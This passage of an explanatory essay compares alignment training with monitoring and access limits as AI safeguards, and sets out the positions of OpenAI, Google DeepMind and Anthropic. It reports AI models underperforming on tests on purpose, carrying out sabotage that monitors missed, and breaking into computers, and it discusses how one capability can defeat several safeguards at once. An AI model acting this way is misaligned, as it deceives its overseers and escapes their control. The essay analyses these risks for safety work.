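Dung and Mai considered seven alignment methods, most of them ways of training a model, and seven conditions that might make these methods fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be well behaved. Three relatively cheap methods had nearly all the same weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from AI models, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three use the same basic training process and rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The analysis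 was theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They left out monitoring, so their results cannot show how much its weaknesses overlap with those of training.

Mowshowitz expects safeguards to miss many of the same failures when it matters most, because "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". If training fails in a very capable model, the skills that let the model get round one later safeguard will mostly let it get round the others. Four later safeguards should then count as perhaps one extra chance to catch the failure. If each safeguard misses 10% of failures, the four together would miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same failures. Mowshowitz still recommends several layers because they help with misuse and with odd failures that involve no deception.

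There is some evidence that current models can evade monitoring. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on OpenAI's tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, so it seems to be both better behaved and harder to catch. That is probably a good tradeoff for common faults, but less clearly so for catastrophic ones, because the few failures that remain may be the ones the monitor cannot detect.

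A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing safeguards that work differently. A monitor that reads activations may catch failures that a chain-of-thought monitor misses. Limits on access are even more independent, because a computer with no internet connection stays offline whatever the model does. But people have to set up those limits correctly, and in the Claude incidents a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

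### Where the developers stand

None of the three leading developers proposes to rely on monitoring and rollback alone. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. In August 2026 it described three safeguards that should reinforce one another: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a model can access. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, not just before release.

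Its chief scientist is less confident than this arrangement might suggest. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki describes weaknesses in both main ways of training for alignment. The success of rewarding good behaviour depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, for instance, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. The other approach trains a model on well-chosen text to build good character, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to reach them.

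Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models by reading their chains of thought. One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. Because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, Pachocki thinks being able to check alignment methods is arguably even more important for now than the methods themselves. On this view, monitoring is valuable in large part because it shows whether prevention has worked.

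Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said there was one strong argument for continuing quickly: people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against other AI. But Pachocki warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Pachocki also wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards.

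Google DeepMind puts the safeguards in a similar order. Shah and colleagues make training an aligned model the first line of defence. In case that fails, the second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm. The researchers also advise caution about using the monitor as a training signal. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had helped to build monitors into the agents that Google uses internally and was still improving their coverage, according to its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026).

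Anthropic's position is harder to compare. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. It later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked those attacks. This supports the claim for that product, but not for the internal tests where the attacks occurred. Axios also reported that both companies were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping them.
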